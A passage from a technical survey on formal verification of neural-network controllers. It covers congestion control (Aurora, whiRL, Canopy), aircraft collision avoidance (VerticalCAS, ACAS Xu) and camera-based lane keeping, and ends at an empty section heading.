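A bridge can also help when part of the plant's state is hidden. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describe a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. The network reads neither the wind nor the car's sideways velocity. It gets only the current position reading r and the previous one q, each wrong by up to 0.25, and returns a change in velocity a. The wind shifts by at most 1 per step. The network must satisfy this condition whenever r and q are both between −3.25 and 3.25:

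|a + 2r − q| < 1.25

The condition keeps the car's predicted position within 1.25 of the road's centre. The car has just moved about r − q, so without steering it would next be at about 2r − q, and steering adds a. Sensor errors can put the prediction off by 0.75, because the prediction counts r twice, and a shift in the wind can add another 1. The true position then stays within 3 of the centre and the next reading within 3.25, so the condition applies again at the next step.

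The plant's half of this proof contains wind and velocity, the network's half contains neurons, and the two share only two readings and an action. As with the braking car, a remembered reading replaces an unmeasured speed. The inequality for the vancomycin network links the two halves of its proof in the same way, through one reading and one dose.

In both cases people derived the condition by hand from the plant's equations. Daggitt and colleagues automate the connection between the two halves of the proof. The user writes the condition once in their language, Vehicle, and the software translates it for the network solver and for a theorem prover. They proved the plant's half for the car in four provers. Earlier work of this kind had joined the halves on paper, so nothing checked that both used the same condition.

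### Why each query starts again

Cutting a problem makes each query smaller, but the network's side still contains ReLUs. Each ReLU can be on or off, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations, and a solver may have to rule out many of these one by one. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that verifiers usually discard what they learned from one query before starting the next, even when the two are nearly identical.

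Whether an interpolant can be safely reused depends on how the query changes. The condition h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 works for inputs between 0 and 1. If the inputs range up to 2, it is false, because x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 give h₁ = 2. If they range only up to 0.5, it is true but too weak to prove y ≤ 0.5. In general, an interpolant remains valid when A or B becomes stricter, but may fail when either becomes looser.

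Elsaleh and colleagues prove the same rule for conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that a solver has ruled out. A conflict stays valid in a new query if that query allows no inputs or bad outputs that the old one excluded. Their tool saves conflicts and reuses them in these narrower queries. Reuse made a search over different amounts of noise on images of digits 1.35 times as fast on average. The speedup was 1.92 times for queries about a spacecraft docking system, where each query that timed out was split into narrower ones that could inherit all its conflicts. Refining an abstraction by splitting groups of states also produces narrower queries, so conflicts from a large group would remain valid for its parts.

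## An internet congestion controller that sees recent measurements

The steering network in the crosswind example read the current and previous positions. Internet congestion controllers use a longer history of measurements because they cannot observe the network link they must not overload.

A computer sending data must choose how many packets to send per second. If it sends faster than the slowest link on the route can carry, packets wait in that link's buffer and arrive late. Once the buffer is full, the link drops new packets. If it sends too slowly, it wastes capacity. The sender observes only which packets arrived and how long they took, not the link's bandwidth, the length of the queue or the number of competing senders.

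Aurora, the neural network introduced in *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), adjusts the sending rate step by step. For each recent step it reads three measurements:

- The *latency ratio* is the current latency divided by the lowest latency seen so far. A value near 1 suggests that there is almost no queue.
- The *sending ratio* is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived. It is 1 when nothing is lost and 2 when half the packets are.
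- The *latency gradient* shows whether latency is rising or falling.

The neural network computes a number a from these measurements. The sending rate x becomes x(1 + αa) if a is positive or zero and x/(1 − αa) if a is negative, where α is a fixed constant. With α = 0.1, an output of 1 raises the rate by 10 percent and an output of −1 divides it by 1.1. Training rewards throughput and penalises latency and packet loss. According to *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), Aurora trains on one sender, one receiver and a single link, whose bandwidth, latency, loss rate and buffer size vary.

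The network outputs a relative change to the sending rate, but its inputs do not include the rate itself. They can reflect one measurement from long before the window began, the lowest latency so far.

### Windows as states

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues built a verifier called whiRL and tested it on Aurora (*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, 2021). The network they used had only 48 neurons and took 30 inputs from a window of ten steps. The original neurons used a smooth function that their solver, Marabou, could not handle, so they retrained the network with ReLUs and got similar rewards. Amir, Schapira and Katz extended the tool to whiRL 2.0 (*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

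In this approach, a state is the whole window of measurements. Each step drops the oldest entry and adds a new one, so if a window of three sending ratios is (1, 1, 2), the next must be (1, 2, n) for some new reading n. Eliyahu and colleagues also let the network's output determine the sending rate for the newest entry. But their definition has no equation relating that rate to latency or loss, so the new measurements can take any values within the input bounds.

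This abstraction leaves out the link. It allows every sequence of readings that a real link could produce within those bounds, as well as many that no real link could produce. A proof therefore holds for every such link, including one whose bandwidth changes at every step. Eliyahu and colleagues also treat every window as a possible initial state, because a route may change or other traffic may appear at any moment.

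With every window allowed at the start, a safety property of a single decision becomes a question about the network alone: is there any window for which it makes the wrong choice? Steps matter only for properties that say something must *eventually* happen, which are called liveness properties. Eliyahu and colleagues checked one safety property and three liveness properties:

| | Conditions throughout the window | Requirement | Result | Time |
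|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | The rate eventually changes | No violation found for k up to 10 | Seconds |
| 2 | Excellent | The rate eventually rises | Refuted at k = 2 | Seconds |
| 3 | Heavy loss | The rate falls at the next step | Refuted at k = 1 | Seconds |
| 4 | Heavy loss | The rate eventually falls | No violation found for k up to 8 | Up to hours; no answer in 24 hours for k = 9 or 10 |

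"Excellent" means that latency is within 1 percent of its minimum, the latency gradient is between −0.01 and 0.01, and no packets are lost. In "heavy loss", the latency conditions are the same but at least half the packets are lost, which can happen when a link has almost no buffer. k limits the length of the runs that the tool examines.

In the violation of property 2, the network keeps lowering the rate on an excellent connection until the rate reaches the minimum, then keeps it there. In the violation of property 3, it leaves the rate unchanged despite high, fluctuating loss.

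The two results without violations were not yet proofs. For liveness, whiRL searches for a cycle of windows in which the required action never happens. A longer cycle could still exist, and so could a bad run that never repeats, because there are infinitely many windows. Eliyahu and colleagues left runs that never repeat to future work.

### Induction over several steps

whiRL 2.0 adds k-induction, which can turn a search over a few steps into a proof for all of them. For a safety property it has two parts:

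1. No run from an initial state reaches an unsafe state within its first k states.
2. Whenever k consecutive states are safe, the next state is safe too.

With k = 1, this is ordinary induction. A larger k can help when knowing that one state is safe isn't enough to prove that the next one is. In the Fibonacci program, a ≥ 0 is not an inductive invariant, because the next a depends on b. But the first two values of a are 0 and 1, and each later value is the sum of the previous two, so it is nonnegative if they are. Induction with k = 2 therefore proves a ≥ 0 without using b, which the proof by ordinary induction needed.

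To prove a liveness property for runs of any length, it is enough to show that the required action occurs at least once in every k consecutive states.

Overlapping windows can make such a proof possible. Suppose a toy controller reads an older sending ratio r₁ and a newer one r₂, both between 2 and 5, and outputs r₂ − 2r₁. It should lower the rate, since at least half the packets are being lost. It doesn't always do so, because on the window (2, 4) the output is 0 and the rate stays the same. But the next window is (4, n), and its output, n − 8, is at most −3. In general, a nonnegative output requires r₂ to be at least 4, which forces a negative output at the next step. The controller therefore lowers its rate at least once in every two steps of heavy loss. The proof only needs the new reading to be at most 5. It would fail if the windows did not have to overlap, because (2, 4) could then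 occur twice in a row.

The tool runs both kinds of check at k = 1 and then at larger values until it finds a violation or a proof. According to Amir and colleagues' summary, it resolved all four Aurora properties at k = 1 or k = 2. The earlier search had already ruled out violations of properties 1 and 4 at those lengths, so the tool must have proved these two. The result for property 4 is more striking because the search for cycles had taken hours at k = 8 and still left longer runs unresolved.

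### Finding a weaker guarantee

When a property fails, whiRL 2.0 can search for a weaker one that holds. The user chooses a template that fixes some inputs or outputs and leaves a bound for the tool to find. For property 3, Amir and colleagues ask how heavy the loss must be before the network always lowers its rate. They start with sending ratios between 2 and an upper limit set by the user, then find the lower bound by binary search, with one solver query per step. Binary search works here because narrowing the range can remove violations but never add any.

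For the toy controller, the query finds a violation with ratios between 2 and 5. It finds none when the lower bound is 3.5 or 2.75, but finds one again at 2.375, and the search converges to 2.5. When the ratios are above 2.5, meaning that more than 60 percent of packets are lost, the controller always lowers its rate.

Amir and colleagues call this search invariant inference. But without a model of the link, nothing guarantees that the next reading will be above 2.5, so the bound is not an inductive invariant of the closed loop. An engineer can still use it to see how far the network falls short of the original requirement.

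### Leaving out an input field

The third technique is abstraction. A verifier can drop a field from the state by letting it take any value in its range at every step. The network still receives an input in that position. The field's true values are among those allowed, so a proof for the looser system also holds for the real one.

Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution of a streamed video, shows why this could be useful. One of its inputs is a count of the remaining pieces of the video. The count falls at every step, so no state recurs, and a search for cycles finds nothing even if the network keeps making the same mistake. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore checked only videos of fixed length. Dropping the count would make cycles possible, but a violation found this way might require the count to change in ways that it cannot in a real video.

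Dropping a field can also break the proof. If the toy controller's older reading may take any value, the two windows no longer need to have the same value for the reading they share. The controller can then receive (2, 4) at every step, so the proof that it eventually lowers the rate fails.

Eliyahu and colleagues tested two properties of Pensieve on runs of two to eight steps. The first was that a video should not stay at the lowest resolution throughout when downloads are fast. They refuted it at every length, with videos of up to 36 seconds. The second was that the resolution should not stay high when downloads are slow, and they found no violation. They suspect the results differ because the training reward penalises interruptions heavily. The checks took between a few seconds and about an hour.

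DeepRM, a network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, failed three of four safety properties within seconds. In two of these failures, it tried to schedule a job when no resources were free. Eliyahu and colleagues proved the remaining property, but the number they give for it belongs to the property about small jobs on a half-used cluster, while their description matches the one about a large job on an empty cluster.

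### Readings that no link would produce

Leaving the link out of the abstraction makes proofs apply more broadly but weakens refutations. For example, the abstraction allows a sender to keep lowering its rate forever and still lose half its packets at every step. On a link with constant bandwidth, no other traffic and no random loss, the rate would soon fall below the bandwidth and the losses would stop.

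Eliyahu and colleagues say that an over-permissive step relation can produce spurious counterexamples. They also warn readers to take their negative results "with a grain of salt", but for other reasons: they tested modified networks, some real systems have manual rules that override the network, and the results depend on how long the network was trained and on what data.

The Aurora violation in which the rate sinks to its minimum looks realistic. A lightly used link gives excellent readings, and lowering the rate doesn't worsen them. The controller would still have to receive a particular pattern of tiny latency changes, but these are within the ordinary noise of a connection. The other violation, with fluctuating loss, looks less plausible because if the rate stays constant, the sending ratio can fluctuate only if something else does, such as competing traffic or the link itself.

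A simple model of the link would remove some false alarms. Take a link with constant bandwidth b, no buffer and no other traffic. A sender whose rate x exceeds b measures a sending ratio of x/b. If the ratio is 2 and the sender lowers its rate by 10 percent, the next ratio is 1.8 whatever b is, because b cancels out. When nothing is lost, the sender learns only that b is at least x, which is why some automatically designed controllers track a range of possible bandwidths.

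Under this rule, the toy controller's window (2, 4) would require the sender to double its rate in one step. If the rate can change by at most 10 percent, the window is impossible and the violation disappears. But the same jump from 2 to 4 happens on a real link when a second sender arrives and takes half the bandwidth. The rule removes a false alarm on links with one sender and a true alarm on shared links, so whoever adds it must decide which links the proof should cover.

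In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) leave that decision to the user. They check single decisions, and point out that such a check covers any hidden state of the link that could lead to the same inputs. If the check finds a violation that the user considers too unlikely, the user narrows the input ranges and runs the check again. This manual refinement is only as good as the user's judgment of what a network can do.

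The method was applied to a larger version of Aurora, with layers of 128 neurons and a three-step window. Each query compares two copies of the network on slightly different inputs. Neither better packet delivery nor lower latency should turn a clear increase in the sending rate into a clear decrease. Small noise in all the inputs should not reverse the direction of the rate change at all. For input changes of up to 0.01, three solvers confirmed that all three properties held on 70 percent of each input's range. All three properties failed on the full ranges, but only one solver found the violations, while the other two reached the ten-minute limit.

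With nine inputs, 70 percent of each range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent, of all input combinations by volume. Real traffic may well stay within that part, but the proof does not show that it does.

### Training with a verifier

When a verifier refutes a property, the engineer has to retrain the network with no assurance that the next one will be better. *Canopy* instead uses the verifier during training. An earlier version of the work, *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail. The method starts from Orca, a controller in which a conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, proposes a congestion window, the maximum number of packets that may be in transit at once. A neural network then multiplies the window by a factor between ¼ and 4.

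One performance property says that the congestion window must not grow if queueing delay has been high for several steps, and must not shrink if it has been low. At each training step, the verifier replaces the recent delays with intervals and computes a range that contains every output the network could give. The score is the share of this range that satisfies the property. For example, if the window must not grow and the computed change lies between −2 and 6 packets, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. A pass-or-fail score would give the network little to learn from, because almost everything fails early in training. The best version gave this score a quarter of the weight in the reward and the usual performance measure three quarters.

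Yang and colleagues then tested the controllers on 22 recorded or artificial bandwidth patterns. At every step they split the delay range into 50 parts and checked each one. The new controller passed on all 50 parts in 50 to 66 percent of steps for high delay and 62 to 71 percent for low delay. These shares were 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's. A second controller, trained to tolerate 5 percent noise in the delay reading, passed its own test in 44 to 70 percent of steps, against less than 5 percent for Orca. A step that fails the check is not necessarily a mistake, because the computed range may include outputs the network never gives.

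Each of Canopy's certificates covers one decision and lets only the delay vary, with the other inputs, such as throughput and loss, fixed at the values just measured. It does not rule out a long queue later in the run. These guarantees are narrower than *CCLab* (2026), which tests congestion controllers under adversarial conditions, suggests when it describes Canopy as "providing robustness and performance guarantees". Canopy's training still reduced delay in practice. Its 95th-percentile packet delay was 7 to 38 percent lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29 to 78 percent lower on links with large ones, with similar use of the bandwidth.

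A guarantee about throughput over a whole connection would need a model of the link. If the newest measurement can take any value, it can always be one where almost nothing arrived, so no useful lower bound on throughput can hold. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) explains that such a model for Sage, a more recent learned controller, would have to combine the neural network with the Linux kernel's packet timing, the arrival of acknowledgements, the queue and a changing link, over hundreds of round trips. The paper calls this "intractable in practice" and instead searches for bad scenarios and protects the controller while it runs.

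## Aircraft collision avoidance and the remembered advisory

While a congestion controller like Aurora reads a window of past measurements, VerticalCAS, a simplified collision avoidance system for aircraft, needs to remember only its last advice. Every second, it advises the pilot of its own aircraft, the ownship, whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. It is loosely based on early versions of ACAS X, a family of systems for real aircraft that look up their advice in very large tables. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) replaced the 1.22-gigabyte VerticalCAS table with neural networks that take up 103 kilobytes. The networks gave the same advice as the table 94.9 percent of the time.

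VerticalCAS is now a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks in closed loop with a plant. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the geometry of an encounter by three numbers:

- h is the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, in feet.
- v is the ownship's climb rate in feet per second, negative when it descends.
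- τ is the number of seconds until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated.

A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

There are nine possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" places no restriction on the pilot. "Do not climb" and "do not descend" each rule out one direction, while "climb" and "descend" require a vertical rate of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The other four strengthen a climb or descent by requiring a harder acceleration towards 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute.

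The system contains nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons, reads h, v and τ, and gives every advisory a score. The system issues the advisory with the highest score, which also selects the network for the next second. If the pilot responds with acceleration a, one step is:

h′ = h − v − a/2
v′ = v + a
τ′ = τ − 1
previous advisory′ = the advisory just issued

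The advisory limits a. For "climb", the pilot may choose 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared, which are fixed fractions of gravity.

The benchmark assumes level flight, so it omits the intruder's climb rate. Julian and Kochenderfer removed this variable to simplify the networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses a version that still takes it as an input.

### Same geometry, different advice

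The system uses its previous advisory to keep its advice consistent. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) examines a version that may not go straight from "clear of conflict" to any of the four strengthening advisories, because this could confuse the pilot. It may, however, advise "strengthen climb to 2,500" after "strengthen climb to 1,500", and the paper's solver found 51 geometries in which it does. In the same geometries, the system would have to advise something else if the last advisory had been "clear of conflict", so the controller cannot be described by geometry alone.

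If a proof leaves out the remembered advisory, any of the nine networks could act at each step. Suppose that, with an intruder straight ahead, the "climb" network keeps advising a climb and the "descend" network keeps advising a descent. The real ownship avoids the intruder in either case. But a model without the remembered advisory could alternate between the two networks and stay level until the aircraft collided. This collision is a false alarm that no predicate on the geometry could rule out.

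The previous advisory is part of the controller's memory, but the controller also output it one second earlier, so an observer can record it without looking inside any network. Storing it multiplies the number of states by nine. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that storing it lets the designers penalise reversals while preserving the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The pilot in that model is slow to react to a new advisory and is still following the previous one, so storing the previous advisory also helps to predict how the ownship will move.

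### Sanity checks and closed loops

Much of the early work on verifying neural networks used ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, which advises left or right turns. An early prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and τ (nine values). *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver for ReLU networks and tested it on these networks, which were about ten times as large as earlier tools could handle. Gopinath and colleagues looked for patterns of on and off neurons in one of the 45 networks.

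One property tested was that the network commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers one decision by one network. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "sanity checks" because they should hold but do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart over time.

An input-output property can imply more if it accounts for the aircraft's motion. Julian and colleagues call a state safeable for an advisory if the ownship can follow the advisory for one second and still avoid a collision by switching to a strong climb or descent. If the network always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, an intruder that starts in the safeable region never causes a collision. Checking that the network meets this condition requires only the network, since the definition of safeable already accounts for the motion.

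The definition must also account for a hidden variable, the aircraft's relative horizontal speed, which affects how long they remain horizontally close but is not an input to the networks. Julian and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft never separate horizontally again. Their 42,032 solver queries took 11 hours and found 3,957 violations. Some of these occur where the network would have to switch from "climb" to "descend" at one exact altitude, which a trained approximation can hardly be expected to do.

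Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, checked only the critical states, where the right action still prevents a collision but the wrong one may not. In their simplified game, the intruder tries to intercept the ownship. Of 23.2 million cells, 185,000 were critical, and the solver proved the network safe in only 21,400 of these. More than 90 percent of the rest contained a counterexample. Only 9.9 percent of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell, so ordinary testing would seldom have checked the network's decisions there.

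Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop safety by dividing h, v and τ into a finite abstraction of 653,600 cells. They used a network verifier to find every advisory each of the nine networks could issue in each cell, then computed which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. The search started at τ = 40 and also allowed intruders to appear later from far above or below. It continued past τ = 0 because the aircraft might then fly along together. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds after τ reached zero. This set was an inductive invariant and contained no near collision, so the safety guarantee had no time limit. The network queries took about five and a half hours of processor time.

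The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds immediately, with an acceleration within 5 feet per second squared of a nominal value. With a three-second delay, the pilot may be following any of the last three advisories, so the state must record all three, and longer delays require recording more. Near collisions became reachable in the abstraction with this delay, because the system kept reversing its advice before the pilot had acted on it. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against second reversals and a count of past reversals, and the proof succeeded again.

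### Searching backwards from a collision

The prototype ACAS Xu networks must also cope with a wide range of speeds, which would make a grid of this kind enormous. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backwards from near collisions instead. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their system rounds the state to a grid before running the network, at first to the nearest cell of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The search works as follows:

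1. Divide all near collisions into small sets, each with one possible last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, compute exactly which states lead into it one second later under that advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states, trying each of the five advisories that might have come before. Keep only the states in which the network would really have issued the required advisory.
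4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none are left, no run reaches that set. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete unsafe run.

Because the controller rounds its inputs, the verifier only needs to run the networks, as with Trainify. Each backward step must also account for which network was in use, since the geometry does not determine it.

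The search usually found an unsafe run in less than a minute. To rule out a false alarm, Bak and Tran then replayed the run from the same starting state without rounding, and the original networks failed too.

In one counterexample, the aircraft are at the same altitude and the intruder approaches from behind. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100. They start 61,462 feet apart and would pass more than 4,000 feet from each other if neither turned. The system advises "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then commands a weak right turn for most of the next minute. The turn takes the ownship back into the intruder's path and causes a near collision, with the aircraft 254 feet apart after 61 seconds.

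A second unsafe run seems to stem from how the network represents angles. When the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. At that moment the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and a near collision follows.

Bak and Tran proved safety for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof used a finer grid, took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million sets. It applies to a controller that rounds its inputs, not to the original networks. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, even the original networks failed.

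Random testing found some of these problems, but not the extreme ones. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude contained about 17 near collisions on average. Across 100 such batches, the ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a near collision, whereas the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second.

### Ten seconds of VerticalCAS

The ARCH-COMP benchmark for VerticalCAS covers a much smaller set of encounters. The intruder is between 129 and 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it at one of four rates. The last advisory was "clear of conflict", and τ is 25. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten steps, whatever permitted accelerations the pilot chooses.

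The pilot chooses among three accelerations at each of ten steps, which gives up to 59,049 sequences. Tools that cannot check all of them may fix one strategy for the pilot. The "middle" pilot always takes the middle acceleration, and the "worst" pilot always takes the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach, two of the four tools in the 2026 competition, checked both strategies. JuliaReach checked only the middle one, and immrax did not attempt the benchmark. The tools agreed on every strategy that more than one of them checked, and each check took less than half a second.

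| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle pilot | Closest gap | Worst pilot | Closest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | 109 ft | Verified | 106 ft |
| −22.5 | Verified | 103 ft | Refuted | 98 ft |
| −25.5 | Refuted | 95 ft | Refuted | 89 ft |
| −28.5 | Refuted | 86 ft | Refuted | 79 ft |

The gaps come from the step equations, not the competition, with the ownship starting 129 feet above the intruder and the system advising "climb" from the first second. They match all eight outcomes.

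No advice could have satisfied the requirement at the two fastest descents, so they do not reveal a fault in the networks. Even at the hardest permitted acceleration, an ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second is only 99.5 feet above it two seconds later. At −22.5 feet per second with the worst pilot, however, the networks could have kept the aircraft at least 101 feet apart by advising "climb" and then, one second later, "strengthen climb".

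One bad sequence of accelerations is enough to refute the full specification, so it fails at three of the four rates. The competition results don't settle whether it holds at the fourth, −19.5. The "worst" pilot makes the worst choice for the current second, but a different choice might lead to different advice and a smaller gap later. A complete proof would have to cover every possible sequence of accelerations, including the changes of network along the way.

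Ten steps are also too few to show whether the system prevents collisions. Over those steps τ falls from 25 to 15, so the aircraft remain horizontally separated. A vertical gap below 100 feet in this period is not yet a near collision, and a verified run may still lead to a near collision after the tenth step.

VerticalCAS was awkward for the tools because it switches between networks. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for this, so their teams wrote special algorithms. The other 11 benchmarks include a car following another, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so they are much smaller than some networks that tools can verify in isolation.

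*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the same 12 benchmarks, with a fifth tool, NNV. Sasaki and colleagues report that outcomes for the four returning tools were essentially unchanged in 2026. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach cut the time for one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. No tool has solved the spacecraft benchmark, in which the speed limit rises with the distance to the target. This condition is nonlinear in the craft's coordinates, because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares.

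On another benchmark, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

### From a safe envelope to a safe network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a different approach, VerSAILLE, which avoids following the loop step by step. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are permitted in each state. An envelope may permit many actions, and the network can choose among them for comfort or efficiency. If every permitted action has already been proved safe for unlimited time, we only need to show that the network always chooses a permitted action.

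Their running example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, c the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between decisions. Braking fully uses up c²/(2B) of the gap, so the envelope has the invariant

p > 0 and p ≥ c²/(2B)

Full braking is always permitted. Holding the current speed is permitted only if the car will still have room to stop at the next decision:

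p − T·c > c²/(2B)

Teuber and colleagues use B = 100 and T = 0.1. A car with a closing speed of 20 then needs a gap of 2 to stop and covers another 2 before the next decision, so it may hold its speed only if the gap is more than 4. Similar conditions apply to other accelerations.

For every p and c that satisfy the invariant, the network must output an action that the envelope permits. As with the vancomycin network, an input-output check then gives a guarantee for unlimited time. The condition plays the same role as the bridge predicate in the maze proofs. The invariant contains only the gap and the closing speed, both of which are inputs to the network.

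The squared terms are a problem because most network solvers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace curves with straight-line bounds and use a network solver to list every region where the network might break the rule. Within each of these regions, every neuron is either always on or always off, so the network reduces to a linear formula in its inputs. An SMT solver can then check the exact condition there without representing the neurons.

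One car-control network with four layers of 64 neurons output unsafe actions for about 3 percent of its inputs. After two rounds of extra training on those input regions, a 124-second check showed it was safe except at gaps of 0.08 or less, where a simple emergency brake could take over.

Earlier work on ACAS X had already produced an envelope for VerticalCAS. Teuber and colleagues used it to check networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, which are larger than those in the competition. They considered a level intruder up to 8,000 feet above or below, with τ between 6 and 40 seconds, and ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six they tested failed. Listing every unsafe region took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and produced 5,259 to 49,428 regions.

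In one of these failures, the network reverses the previous "climb" advisory and advises the ownship to strengthen a descent, which leads to an avoidable near collision six seconds later. If the previous advisory had been different, the controller would have used a different network for the same geometry.

The two passing networks do not make the whole system safe, because each new advisory determines which network is used next. After "do not climb", the system may advise "descend", and a network that failed would then choose the next advisory. To guarantee safety for a complete encounter, every network that could be selected would have to pass. The two networks also passed only under the assumption that the intruder flies level. Both had counterexamples when it could climb or descend.

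These failures do not contradict the grid-based proof by Julian and Kochenderfer, which covered different networks and encounters that began at long range or with a large vertical gap. VerSAILLE requires correct advice in every state of the envelope's invariant, including combinations of geometry and previous advisory that may never occur in such encounters. Excluding those combinations would require a smaller invariant that relates the geometry to the previous advisory.

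## Controllers that steer by camera

The VerticalCAS networks take the aircraft's relative altitude and climb rate as inputs, so a proof can use the same variables as the safety property. A controller that steers by camera receives pixels instead. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways, takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Safety depends on the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the direction it points, neither of which is among those numbers.

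A proof would need a formula that connects the observable pixels to the hidden true position by defining which pictures a camera at each position could take. The formula would have to cover every paint mark, shadow and puddle, and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that no interpretable equation maps a physical state to an image. The proof also can't leave this connection out the way the Aurora proofs left out the network link. Its model would then allow a camera at the left edge of the taxiway to deliver a picture from the right edge, and the controller would steer the aircraft onto the grass.

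Many camera-driven systems have two stages. A perception network estimates position and heading from the image, and a short conventional program turns the estimates into a steering command. Verifiers can model the camera and perception network together as a relation between the true values and the estimates, so the proof does not have to include the pixels.

### Regions of safe estimates

Suppose a car is y metres to the right of its lane's centre. The network estimates this distance as z, and the program moves the car z/2 metres to the left, so the next position is y − z/2. The invariant is that the car stays within 1 metre of the centre. A step preserves it exactly when

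2y − 2 ≤ z ≤ 2y + 2

At y = 1, every estimate from 0 to 4 is safe, so the estimate can be up to one metre too low or three metres too high.

This condition contains the true position and the estimate, but no pixels or neurons. It is a bridge predicate like the one in the maze proofs, for a cut between the perception network and the steering program. In the maze, a network solver could check that the network satisfied the bridge. Here that half of the proof would need the missing formula for the camera. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, therefore prove the half about the program and the vehicle, and measure the other half on sampled images:

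1. Divide the possible positions and headings into rectangular regions.
2. In each region, run the network on many images and fit a linear function that predicts the estimate from the true values. This captures any systematic bias.
3. Use an optimiser to find how far an estimate can be from this prediction before some state in the region breaks the invariant. The safe estimates form a circle around the prediction.
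4. Take fresh images and count how many of the network's estimates fall inside the circle. Hsieh and colleagues call this share the precision.

Step 3 covers every state in the region and every estimate in the circle. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, then confirmed the result on the code for the steering program and vehicle model. Step 4 covers only the images in the sample.

One of the two test vehicles was a simulated electric car that used the network LaneNet to find its lane. The regions covered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees off, and the car had to stay within 2 metres. The images showed straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, with at least 300 images per region. The other was a small farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco at five stages of growth. It hits the plants if it strays more than 22.8 centimetres.

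With 160 regions for the car, precision exceeded 90 percent in several. It was lower with 40 regions, because the worst state in a region determines the size of the circle for the whole region. Restricting the test to two-lane roads raised precision because the network's estimates varied less.

Near the lane centre, the precision was close to zero for both vehicles because the chosen invariant requires that the tracking error never grow. In the example above, this would mean |y − z/2| ≤ |y|, or 0 ≤ z ≤ 4y for a car on the right. At y = 0.1 the estimate must lie between 0 and 0.4, and at y = 0 it must be exactly 0, which no real network achieves. The precision was also low where the car is off centre but already points back towards the centre, because the two errors cancel in the formula that combines them. Two other error formulas moved the regions of low precision but did not remove them.

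Hsieh and colleagues consider the gap at the centre harmless because the car is where it should be. That is plausible, but a car that steers well spends most of its time there, and the proof no longer covers a run once an estimate falls outside its circle. An invariant that bounds the distance, as in the example, would allow some estimation error at the centre.

Even a precision of 90 percent does not mean a 90 percent chance of safety, because the sample gives equal weight to every position and condition, while a real drive encounters some more often than others.

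### A model built from error rates

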